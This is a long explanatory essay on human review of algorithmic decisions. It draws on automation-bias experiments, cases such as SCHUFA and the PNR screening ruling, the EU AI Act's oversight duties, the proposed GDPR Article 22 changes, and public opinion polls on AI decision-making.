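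Some regulators treat frequent agreement with a machine as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its decisions. Green objects that a system needing many corrections should be improved or abandoned. Requiring reviewers to disagree can also force mistakes. If a machine gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, a reviewer who overturns 150 must overturn at least 50 correct ones.

A human reviewer who almost never disagrees with an algorithm is worrying. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials in Catalonia depart only 3.2% of the time from the ratings of RisCanvi, a program that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Only about 18% of the prisoners it rates high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest automation bias but don't prove it, because a group in which 18% reoffend could still be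 much riskier than the rest, and the officials may mostly be agreeing with low ratings.

Agudo and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on whether it matters when people see a machine's advice. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave sensible assessments of the first two defendants, but its assessment of the third contradicted the witnesses. Half of the participants saw the assessments before giving their own judgment, and half saw them afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, especially when they saw it first. Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer is a simple remedy, but it uses up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

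### Why some reviewers do better

Reviewers also do badly when they have no information that the machine lacks. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American teenagers had done in a maths test, the task from Dietvorst's adjustment study. Participants could take their predictions from a statistical model or from another person, and were told truthfully that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the prediction unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the model seven percentage points more often and felt more confident in the result.

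Participants' adjustments made the model's predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust the predictions that were furthest from the truth, and tended to change them by less when they did. They could not recognise a bad prediction, because they saw the same nine facts about each student that the model had used and never learned the right answers. Even so, the vast majority said that a human should almost always monitor algorithmic decisions. Sele and Chugunova add that the results could differ with an expert reviewer or a less reliable system.

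*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, studied staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Green mentions this result as an exception to the general pattern. The staff had an advantage over the Zurich students because they knew what the caller had said and could look at the family's records.

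Judges show the same contrast. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) compared American bail judges with an algorithm in the cases where the judges overrode it. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. So whether a defendant gains from having a human in the loop may depend on the judge.

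The largest summary of such evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which covers 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved a decision. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The combination usually helped when people alone were better than the AI, probably because they could then tell when to trust it.

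Organisations usually adopt software because it makes better decisions than their staff, and staff are least able to improve on the software when it outperforms them. This is a problem for laws that require human review. But the software that governments buy is not always better than the people using it. In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues published an analysis of a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a pretrial risk score in some cases and not in others. The score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following the score alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

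Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. A 2025 study followed doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, these doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before it was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a reviewer who was good enough when a system was introduced may not be a few years later.

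Careful organisation can make better use of the people who remain. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI system sorted breast scans by risk, sending most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The final results, published in 2026, showed that the AI-supported arrangement did no worse on cancers that went unnoticed until after the screening, with 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The trial did not test the AI without radiologists, so it cannot show how much they added, but it does support giving people the cases where a second look is most likely to matter.

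### Other jobs for the human, and the blame

All this counts against human review only if its purpose is to correct mistakes. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely say what they want the human to do, so no one can tell whether the human is doing it. Besides correcting errors, the person might take over when a system breaks down, explain its decisions, show respect, slow it down or help people use it. Some of these jobs conflict with accuracy. Requiring a person to approve every share trade will slow trading, which a regulator worried about high-speed trading may want.

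So the calculation with 105 errors doesn't settle whether a benefits office should employ reviewers. If their job is to listen to claimants and give them reasons, the office might accept five extra mistakes in 1,000 cases. It could also have an employee hear the claimant and explain the decision, but let the employee change it only if the claimant shows that a fact is wrong. That would keep *f* low, but it would do little for a claimant who wanted an exception.

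Taking responsibility is the most troublesome of these jobs, because organisations can blame someone for a decision that the person had no real power to change. Crootof and colleagues cite M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang, who call such a person a "liability sponge". Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes how the organisation benefits when the operator takes the blame and so shields the technology and the people who designed, bought and installed it.

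In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit another ship, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let steering control pass between stations by accident. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Boeing similarly blamed the pilots at first when two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators later found a design flaw in the automated flight control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, so training materials did not tell pilots enough.

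The same thing can happen when an algorithm judges people. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system falsely matched him. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers, with the chief citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief himself estimated that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose, in a city with a large Black population, to use a system known to be less accurate on Black faces.

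Requiring a human in the loop can make this worse. Green describes how Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but called it only a "second opinion" for staff when people criticised it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a similar position in Eric Loomis's case in 2016. The court let judges consult COMPAS scores because they would use their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing if it isn't allowed to change any sentences.

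Green would place the responsibility with the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. It would then have to publish the justification and wait for public review and approval. Michigan's unemployment agency would have struggled to defend its fraud questionnaires this way, and Australia's government would have had to defend income averaging before sending the first notice. The official who chose the system would answer for the decision and, unlike a reviewer with many files to check, could have refused to use the system. But that official would never meet the people it affects, so this would not satisfy anyone who wants a hearing.

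## EU courts and legislators on what counts as human review, 2022–2026

Green wants agencies to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it, which EU law does not require. Since 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final say on what EU law means, has ruled on what a human reviewer must do, when a score itself counts as a decision, and what explanation people can demand. EU legislators have created new duties to oversee AI systems, postponed them, and begun debating whether to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR.

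### Five wrong matches out of six

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send the booking records of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a special unit in the country concerned. A record can include the passenger's itinerary, contact details, luggage and payment method. The unit's computers compare the records with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals.

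In 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law that applied the directive. Belgian law lets an association bring such a case without an affected individual, as *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains, so the group did not need a passenger whom the computers had wrongly flagged. The court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the EU.

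In 2022 the Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. The unit may pass a match to the police or other authorities only after a person has reviewed it individually. The authorities may not base a decision that significantly affects a passenger on automated processing alone, and if the reviewer's conclusion differs from the automated result, they should prefer the reviewer's.

The main reason was the computers' error rate. In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people they flagged turned out, on individual review, to be wrong matches. The Court concluded that the system's suitability for fighting crime depended essentially on the human check working properly.

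A reviewer has a good chance of reducing errors here, because so many of the computer's results are wrong. Suppose the computer flags 600 people, 500 of them innocent. A reviewer who clears 80% of the innocent people, and mistakenly clears 20% of the 100 real suspects, corrects 400 errors and creates 20. The total falls from 500 to 120, although one of the 20 suspects mistakenly cleared could be a terrorist.

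The five-in-six figure comes from the reviewers themselves, so it can't show how often they were right. If a reviewer wrongly cleared a trafficker, the statistics would have recorded a mistake by the computer. The reviewers also couldn't catch dangerous people the computers had missed, because they saw only flagged passengers. The Court acknowledged that such misses were possible but did not think they made the system unsuitable.

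The ruling also requires the reviewer to look for discriminatory results as well as innocent people. The criteria may not put people at a particular disadvantage because of characteristics such as their religion or ethnic origin, even if the wording is neutral. Member states must give reviewers clear, objective rules so that they treat passengers consistently. One of Woodruff's participants wanted a very different kind of reviewer, a housing officer who could make an exception for a tenant in trouble.

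The Court also ruled out machine-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention or review, because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. It warned that it might be impossible to understand why an opaque program had flagged somebody. A reviewer would then have no reasons to check, and the passenger might be unable to challenge the result in court. The ban applies even if the learning system makes fewer mistakes than fixed criteria would. That fits the values explanation, because the ban preserves somebody's ability to answer for the result, but the ban also guards against mistakes that nobody can detect.

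### When a score is the decision

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the case, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay by placing them in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave alike.

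OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal what went into the score or how much each factor counted, saying these were trade secrets. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no action against the company, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden.

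The German court found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice therefore held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, OQ might not have been able to get an explanation from either company, since SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a score when it had officially decided nothing, and the bank that made the decision generally would not know how the score worked.

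The Court said the purpose of Article 22 is to protect people against the particular risks of automated processing. It mentioned discrimination and the need to minimise errors, but not dignity. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anybody complains. The prohibition depends on the absence of a person, not on either risk being present in a particular case, so an agency whose scores were always right would still need one of the three exceptions.

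The ruling also strengthened Article 22 for decisions that national law authorises, where its protection was weakest. The Court held that safeguards for these decisions must include at least the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. They must also include steps to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law properly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

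It is less clear how much a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as a decision. In SCHUFA's case, the answer came from the German court's factual finding about refusals (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A bank employee who turns down 98 of 100 applicants with low scores may be copying the score, or may have studied every file and agreed with the score 98 times. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, but the employee really makes the decisions only in the second. To tell the two apart, a court would have to know what the employee read, how long they spent on it, and what would have changed their mind.

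OQ's right to human intervention also applies to the organisation responsible for the automated decision, so if the score is the decision, the person she can ask for works at SCHUFA. That employee can find a mistaken entry in her file but cannot lend her money. This may be enough for people who want an error corrected, but those hoping that a lender will listen and make an exception still need the bank.

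### The reasons behind a €10 refusal

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. This explanation did not help her find out whether her assessment contained a mistake, although a formula with equal weights may predict well, as Dawes found.

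According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information the agency gave CK showed that she had very good credit, but its assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An Austrian court had already ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not given her a proper explanation. That ruling was final, but the authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the agency had told her enough.

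In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, in a form that person can understand. The Court found this right in Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Article 22 does not include the right.

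The Court reasoned that people cannot express a useful opinion about a decision, or contest it, if they do not know why it went against them. For the same reason, it did not accept a complex formula or a detailed description of every step as an explanation. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

Suppose the agency tells a customer, "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two years instead of six months." If she has lived there for five years, she can correct the record. If she did move recently, she can object that a recent move is poor evidence of whether she can pay €10 a month, which is a complaint about the kind of mistake the system makes. She might also accept that people who move often pay less reliably and still think it wrong to deny her a phone because of how other people behave.

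A company could choose a convenient example and leave out that a different age or sex would also have changed the result. The Court partly addressed this by requiring that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. It also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when access would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

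This right does not guarantee contact with a human, because software could write the explanation. It mainly protects people against mistakes they could not otherwise find. Enforcing an individual right can also be slow. In CK's case, the Court ruled more than five years after she had won in Austria, and it sent the case back to Vienna.

### Overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of the burden on organisations. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for credit scoring, hiring, public benefits, education and policing. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it lists five things an overseer must be able to do, depending on the circumstances.

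| What the overseer must be able to do | What this guards against |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Errors, including unexpected kinds |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Errors that a person would let through |
| Interpret its output correctly | Errors in using a sound result |
| Ignore, override or reverse its output in a particular case | Errors, and having nobody with the power to decide otherwise |
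| Interrupt the system or stop it | Errors that repeat across many cases |

The second ability is staying aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. This is a modest goal, since even training does not remove the bias. A separate article of the Act covers the accuracy of the system itself, but Article 14 does not require evidence that the overseer and the system together make fewer mistakes than the system alone.

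Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank could not satisfy this by naming an employee who is not allowed to change a refusal, and it should not name one who has never learned what the score means.

For systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition cameras, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person would wrongly confirm one false match in three, and they judge independently, both would confirm only one in nine. If the second person trusts the first, the figure stays at one in three. The rule allows exceptions for policing and border control where the law treats two checks as disproportionate, although false matches can do some of the worst harm there.

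These duties do not entitle a person to have someone review her case. The online bank that refused the woman a loan of €8,000 must have a competent overseer under Articles 14 and 26, but that overseer might only watch refusal rates and never read an individual application. She could complain to a regulator that the bank lacked proper oversight, whereas the GDPR lets her ask for someone to intervene in her own case.

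Unlike her right, a duty on the bank protects customers who never complain. An overseer who notices that the system rejects everyone with a hyphenated surname can help all of them at once. But the duty does little for someone who wants to be heard.

Article 86 gives people a right only to an explanation. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects someone, and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if an employee made the decision. So if a bank escapes Article 22 by having an employee review every refusal beforehand, its customers could still ask for an explanation.

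As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind the bank. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems such as credit scoring, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval on 29 June. The change has been in force since July, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

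The compromise text sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The text attributes the delay to late technical standards, guidance and national authorities, not to doubt about human oversight. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it relies on the same classification of systems as high-risk, so it is uncertain how much people can use it before those dates.

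### A human to close the account

The Platform Work Directive, also adopted in 2024, gives more protection to people who get their work through an app, such as food couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that does equal harm. This applies even if the platform shows that its software is more accurate than its staff, so the rule guards against the lack of a human decision-maker in itself.

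Platform workers also get a right to human review. They can ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person at the platform. If they ask for a review, the platform must give a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. These rules mainly protect against mistakes. A courier whose ratings fell because police had closed a road can supply a fact missing from the app's data, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

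The words "or supported" make this right broader than Article 22, so a platform cannot avoid it by having a manager approve each recommendation. The directive also protects the staff who oversee the systems from dismissal or other punishment for doing their job, including overriding automated decisions. Few other rules on human review address the possibility that reviewers approve automated decisions because they could be fired for overriding them.

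The ban on automatic account closures does not resolve a problem that the SCHUFA ruling raised. If a manager closes 200 accounts in an afternoon because the software recommended it, a human has formally made each decision. Courts will have to decide whether that counts as human review.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In the other part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to replace the right in Article 22 of the GDPR with a statement that organisations may make solely automated decisions in the three cases that are now exceptions. Since the Court already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions, this would change less than it seems to, although the article would no longer begin by stating a right.

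A second change matters more in practice. It would broaden the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. The bank with a few dozen loan applications a week would then find it much easier to justify automatic refusals, though its customers would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

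Under the proposal, people who want a human to correct mistakes would therefore keep most of what the law now offers, provided they know about the decision and complain. People who believe a person should make the decision in the first place would lose more, because the proposal treats human involvement as a remedy for wrong decisions and would no longer require a company with enough staff to justify not using them.

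The EU's data protection authorities published a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. They supported some of the simplification but urged lawmakers not to adopt a narrower definition of personal data. The GDPR applies only to personal data, so under a narrower definition Article 22 could cover fewer decisions even if its text did not change.

The member states also had doubts. On 20 February, their negotiators received a first compromise draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22 and the new definition of personal data. EDRi welcomed this.

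On 21 October, EU governments agreed on their negotiating position for the Digital Omnibus, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It is not yet law, and Cornelißen notes that any line could still change in negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission. The Parliament is likely to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). As of December 2026, the original wording of Article 22 therefore still applies, as the Court has interpreted it.

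### Britain's shorter route

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British organisations may now make significant decisions without human involvement on most of the legal grounds for using data, including their own legitimate interests. They do not have to show that automation is necessary for a contract or get explicit consent from the person affected. As in the GDPR, tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, which is a safeguard against errors that affect particular groups.

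Organisations must still tell people about these decisions, let them respond, and provide human intervention if they ask. A British bank can therefore let software refuse the €8,000 loan even if it has plenty of staff to assess the application, as long as someone is available to review the refusal. This may suit an applicant who needs to correct a mistaken entry, but an applicant who thinks a person should have considered the application before the bank refused it no longer has a general rule to rely on.

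## What the public asks for and how many errors it accepts, 2018–2026

In polls, large majorities say they want human review of algorithmic decisions. But the polls cover different things, and few surveys have also included questions about how many mistakes people expect or would accept.

### Four programs in 2018

For Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), researchers described four computer programs to a national sample of American adults. One scored people's finances from data about their behaviour, to help companies decide whom to offer a loan. Another scored prisoners who were up for parole, a third scored videos of job interviews, and a fourth read résumés and passed on only those that reached a certain score. Respondents said whether each program would be effective, fair and acceptable, and explained in their own words why they accepted it or not.

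Pew Research Center ran the survey from 29 May to 11 June 2018. The margin of error was 2.4 percentage points, according to *Public attitudes toward algorithms shaped by privacy concerns, desire for ‘human element’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

| Program | Would be effective | Unacceptable | Most common objection (share of objectors) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal finance score | 54% | 68% | It violates privacy (26%) |
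| Parole risk score | 49% | 56% | Every person or situation is different (26%) |
| Video interview analysis | 39% | 67% | It is flawed or would not work (20%) |
| Résumé screening | 47% | 57% | It removes the human element (36%) |

Doubts about whether the programs work cannot explain all of these objections. Since 54% thought the finance score would be effective and 68% found it unacceptable, at least 22% must have thought both. But "effective" here meant good at finding customers for companies, and many people objected to the snooping. Having an employee review the score would not address that objection, because it would let one more person see their private data.

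In three of the four cases, majorities objected even though the program only produced a score to help a person decide. In the fourth, résumé screening, nobody looked at the résumés the program rejected, and objectors mentioned the lack of human involvement most often. There, 36% of objectors mentioned it, or about a fifth of all adults, compared with 12% of objectors in the parole case, or about 7% of all adults.

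Even people who mention the human element may be thinking about errors, and want a human because a human would make different ones. A 72-year-old woman complained that résumé screening was "taking away the human component", then asked what would happen to a very qualified person who couldn't afford a professional résumé writer. A 54-year-old man wrote that "the best way to evaluate humans is with humans", but he worried that a program would reject people over minor quirks in terminology.

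### A person to talk to, a second look, or control over AI

Polls in 2026 found large majorities in favour of human involvement, but they often used similar words for quite different requests.

Some people want a human to talk to. In June 2026, The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* reported on a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 American adults. More than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, in court, in schools and at benefits offices. Support crossed party lines and included people with the most positive views of AI. A receptionist with no power to change decisions could satisfy such a right.

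Some people want a person to check what AI does. In a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June, 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that answers depended heavily on the task. For translating health information, 52% would accept AI with human review, another 26% would accept it without review, and 12% opposed using AI. For insurance decisions, 5% would let AI decide alone and 46% wanted no AI at all.

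The same people were almost evenly split on whether AI would improve patients' health (37%) or make it worse (36%). But 47% expected it to worsen relationships between patients and providers, and only 10% expected it to improve them. Their discomfort therefore probably doesn't come only from fear of worse treatment. They may also be worried about their relationship with their doctor, or about privacy, which 51% expected AI to worsen. In November, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reported a Gallup poll which found that patients are more open to AI decisions about their care than providers assume, but that human oversight is what persuades them.

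For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 American adults between 19 and 23 March and asked what they would prefer if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Most (81%) wanted both the AI and a human, 14% would rely solely on a human, and 3% would rely solely on the AI.

The 81% who wanted both the tool and a radiologist are weaker evidence against the error-rate explanation than they seem. A tool can be more accurate than a radiologist overall and still miss things the radiologist would see, so someone who only wants fewer mistakes could reasonably ask for both. The 14% who chose the radiologist alone are harder to explain this way, though they may not have believed that the tool was more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, linked the wish for a human second opinion to the lack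 of trust in AI throughout the poll.

Many people want a human to make the decision, not just review it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults from 5 July to 1 August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. About a third (34%) would let it assist with hiring, and 26% with parole. Between 45% and 54% wanted no AI in these decisions, which goes further than asking for a human in the loop. The researchers recruited people online using quotas rather than at random, so their percentages are less reliable than Pew's.

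A third request concerns AI as a whole. About eight in ten American adults told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (October 2026) connects this to the fear that powerful models could escape human control and hurt humanity. The result is almost no evidence of demand for a human in the loop, because a bank could have an employee review every refused loan without making such models easier to control, and a government could keep them firmly under control and still let software refuse loans.

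Regulation of AI in health care lies somewhere in between. In September, Health Tech World's *Public wants safety and human oversight at heart of AI regulation* (2026) covered research by the Health Foundation, a British charity. The main finding was that the public wants regulation to put safety and accuracy before speed and innovation. A regulator could pursue safety and accuracy by testing software before hospitals buy it, without anyone reviewing an individual patient's case.

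### More people want no AI at all

Most of these polls were taken only once, but Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) repeated theirs for *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both samples were representative of Swiss adults. Respondents considered seven decisions, including whether to grant a loan, invite someone to a job interview or release a prisoner, and chose the best way to make each one. The table averages their answers across all seven.

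| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI decides alone | 8% | 7% |
| AI decides, but a human always checks and can intervene | 30% | 26% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| A human decides without AI | 18% | 26% |

Support for human-only decisions rose by more than seven points while AI was improving quickly. This is evidence against the simplest version of the error-rate explanation, in which people stop asking for a human as machines get better.

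But people respond to how accurate they believe algorithms are. Swiss news coverage of AI grew sharply in this period, and Baumann and colleagues think that stories about bias and invented facts probably made people more sceptical. Someone who had not thought about AI errors in 2022 could read about a chatbot's mistakes in 2023 and come to expect more errors, even though the technology had improved. They might also generalise from the chatbot to a bank's software, as people did in the experiments on algorithmic transference. Also, the software used for loans or parole may not have improved along with chatbots.

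The survey is good evidence that demand for a human in the loop does not simply follow the progress of the technology. But it had no question about how accurate people thought AI was, so it cannot show whether they expected more errors in 2023, tolerated fewer, or had come to care more about something else.

Demand for a human in the loop also hardly changed. The three answers that include a human totaled 90% in 2022 and 92% in 2023. But more people wanted to keep AI out. By 2023, about 40% wanted only humans involved in the decisions with the most serious consequences, such as releasing a prisoner or ending a patient's therapy.

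### One in four wrong, one in sixteen allowed

For *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) had a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany interviewed in person. The interviewers first asked about SCHUFA, the credit agency that scored OQ. They asked people to imagine 100 insolvent people, to estimate how many of them SCHUFA would mistakenly rate as solvent, and to say how many such mistakes would be acceptable at most. They also asked about the opposite mistake.

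The researchers then randomly assigned half the sample to answer similar questions about computer programs and the other half to answer them about human experts. The programs or experts judged whether job applicants were suitable, whether offenders would commit another crime, and whether people with health insurance lived healthily.

People expected algorithms to get about one decision in four wrong, and somewhat fewer in credit scoring, but they would accept error rates of only about 5% to 7%. The table shows the gap between expected and acceptable error rates in percentage points.

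| Judgement | Mistake against the person | Gap | Mistake in the person's favour | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job | Suitable applicant judged unsuitable | 17 | Unsuitable applicant judged suitable | 17 |
| Crime | Harmless offender judged a risk | 18 | Future reoffender judged harmless | 21 |
| Health | Healthy lifestyle judged unhealthy | 16 | Unhealthy lifestyle judged healthy | 17 |
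| Credit | Solvent person judged insolvent | 14 | Insolvent person judged solvent | 14 |

People also cared which mistake an algorithm made, though the differences were small. They thought it worse to miss a future reoffender than to flag an offender who would not reoffend, but worse to reject a suitable job applicant than to let an unsuitable one through. People who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to let unsuitable applicants through, a mistake that might get them a job. This fits the error-type explanation, because people seem to consider who would suffer from each mistake.

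Credit scoring was an exception to this pattern of self-interest. People accepted slightly more mistakes that hurt reliable borrowers than mistakes that favoured unreliable ones, although about 98% of people in Germany are reliable borrowers and only the first kind of mistake can hurt them. The researchers suggest that people may fear harm to the economy more than harm to themselves.

Respondents may not have realised how many reliable borrowers their answers would hurt. Out of 1,000 consumers, about 21 default within a year and 979 do not. At the average error rates people accepted, SCHUFA would correctly flag 20 of the 21 and wrongly flag 58 of the 979. About three in four of the 78 people it flagged would therefore be reliable. Anyone this system turned down would have good reason to ask for human review, even though the system met the public's apparently strict standard.

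Most people did not underestimate how accurate these algorithms are. The researchers converted each person's estimates into a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that a score ranks someone who will default as riskier than someone who will not. Guessing would achieve 50%. SCHUFA reports 81% for its score, and people's estimates implied 80% on average, though 46% of people overestimated its accuracy and 33% underestimated it. For COMPAS, the American risk score, the true figure was 68%, and 61% of people overestimated it.

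Telling the public the truth about these two scores would disappoint more people than it would reassure, which counts against the view that people resist algorithms because they don't know how good they are. But people with lower incomes, less education or recent unemployment were more likely to expect too little. In the American polls, too, people with low incomes were less comfortable with AI in their medical care.

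### Experts make as many mistakes

Rebitschek and colleagues found no consistent difference between the errors people expected from algorithms and from experts. People thought a program would overlook about five fewer suitable applicants in every 100 than a personnel manager would, but would make one or two more mistakes per 100 than a human when judging whether someone lived healthily. The number of errors they would accept was also similar for programs and experts. People over 29 allowed experts one or two more mistakes per 100 than programs, while younger people were more lenient with programs.

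These respondents mostly didn't think that machines make more mistakes than the humans who would replace them. The simplest form of the error-rate explanation assumes that people do think this. If a quarter of decisions are wrong either way, replacing the program with an expert doesn't reduce errors, and the expert's error rate exceeds what people will accept by about as much as the program's does.

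Someone with these beliefs could still want a human as a second check. Suppose a program and an expert each wrongly refuse a quarter of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. If a lender refuses only the applicants whom both would refuse, wrongful refusals fall to 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, which is within the range people said they would accept. But the lender would lose more money on bad applicants. If the program and the expert each wrongly approve a quarter of them, the lender would now approve 44%. Automation bias would also reduce the benefit to good applicants.

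The survey is limited evidence of demand for a human in the loop. Each respondent judged either programs or experts, so nobody compared the two directly. The researchers also didn't ask whether respondents wanted a human involved, so we can't tell whether those who expected the most errors from programs wanted one most.

### False alarms at the border

Finns tolerated many more mistakes in a survey on passenger screening, the kind of system that the Ligue des droits humains challenged in court. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) reports the answers that 1,550 adults gave in April 2023. Each person read a scenario in which a computer flagged some of the 200 passengers on a plane or ferry. Police then studied the flagged passengers' personal information, stopped the real threats and let the innocent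 passengers board. The innocent passengers never learned that anyone had looked into them.

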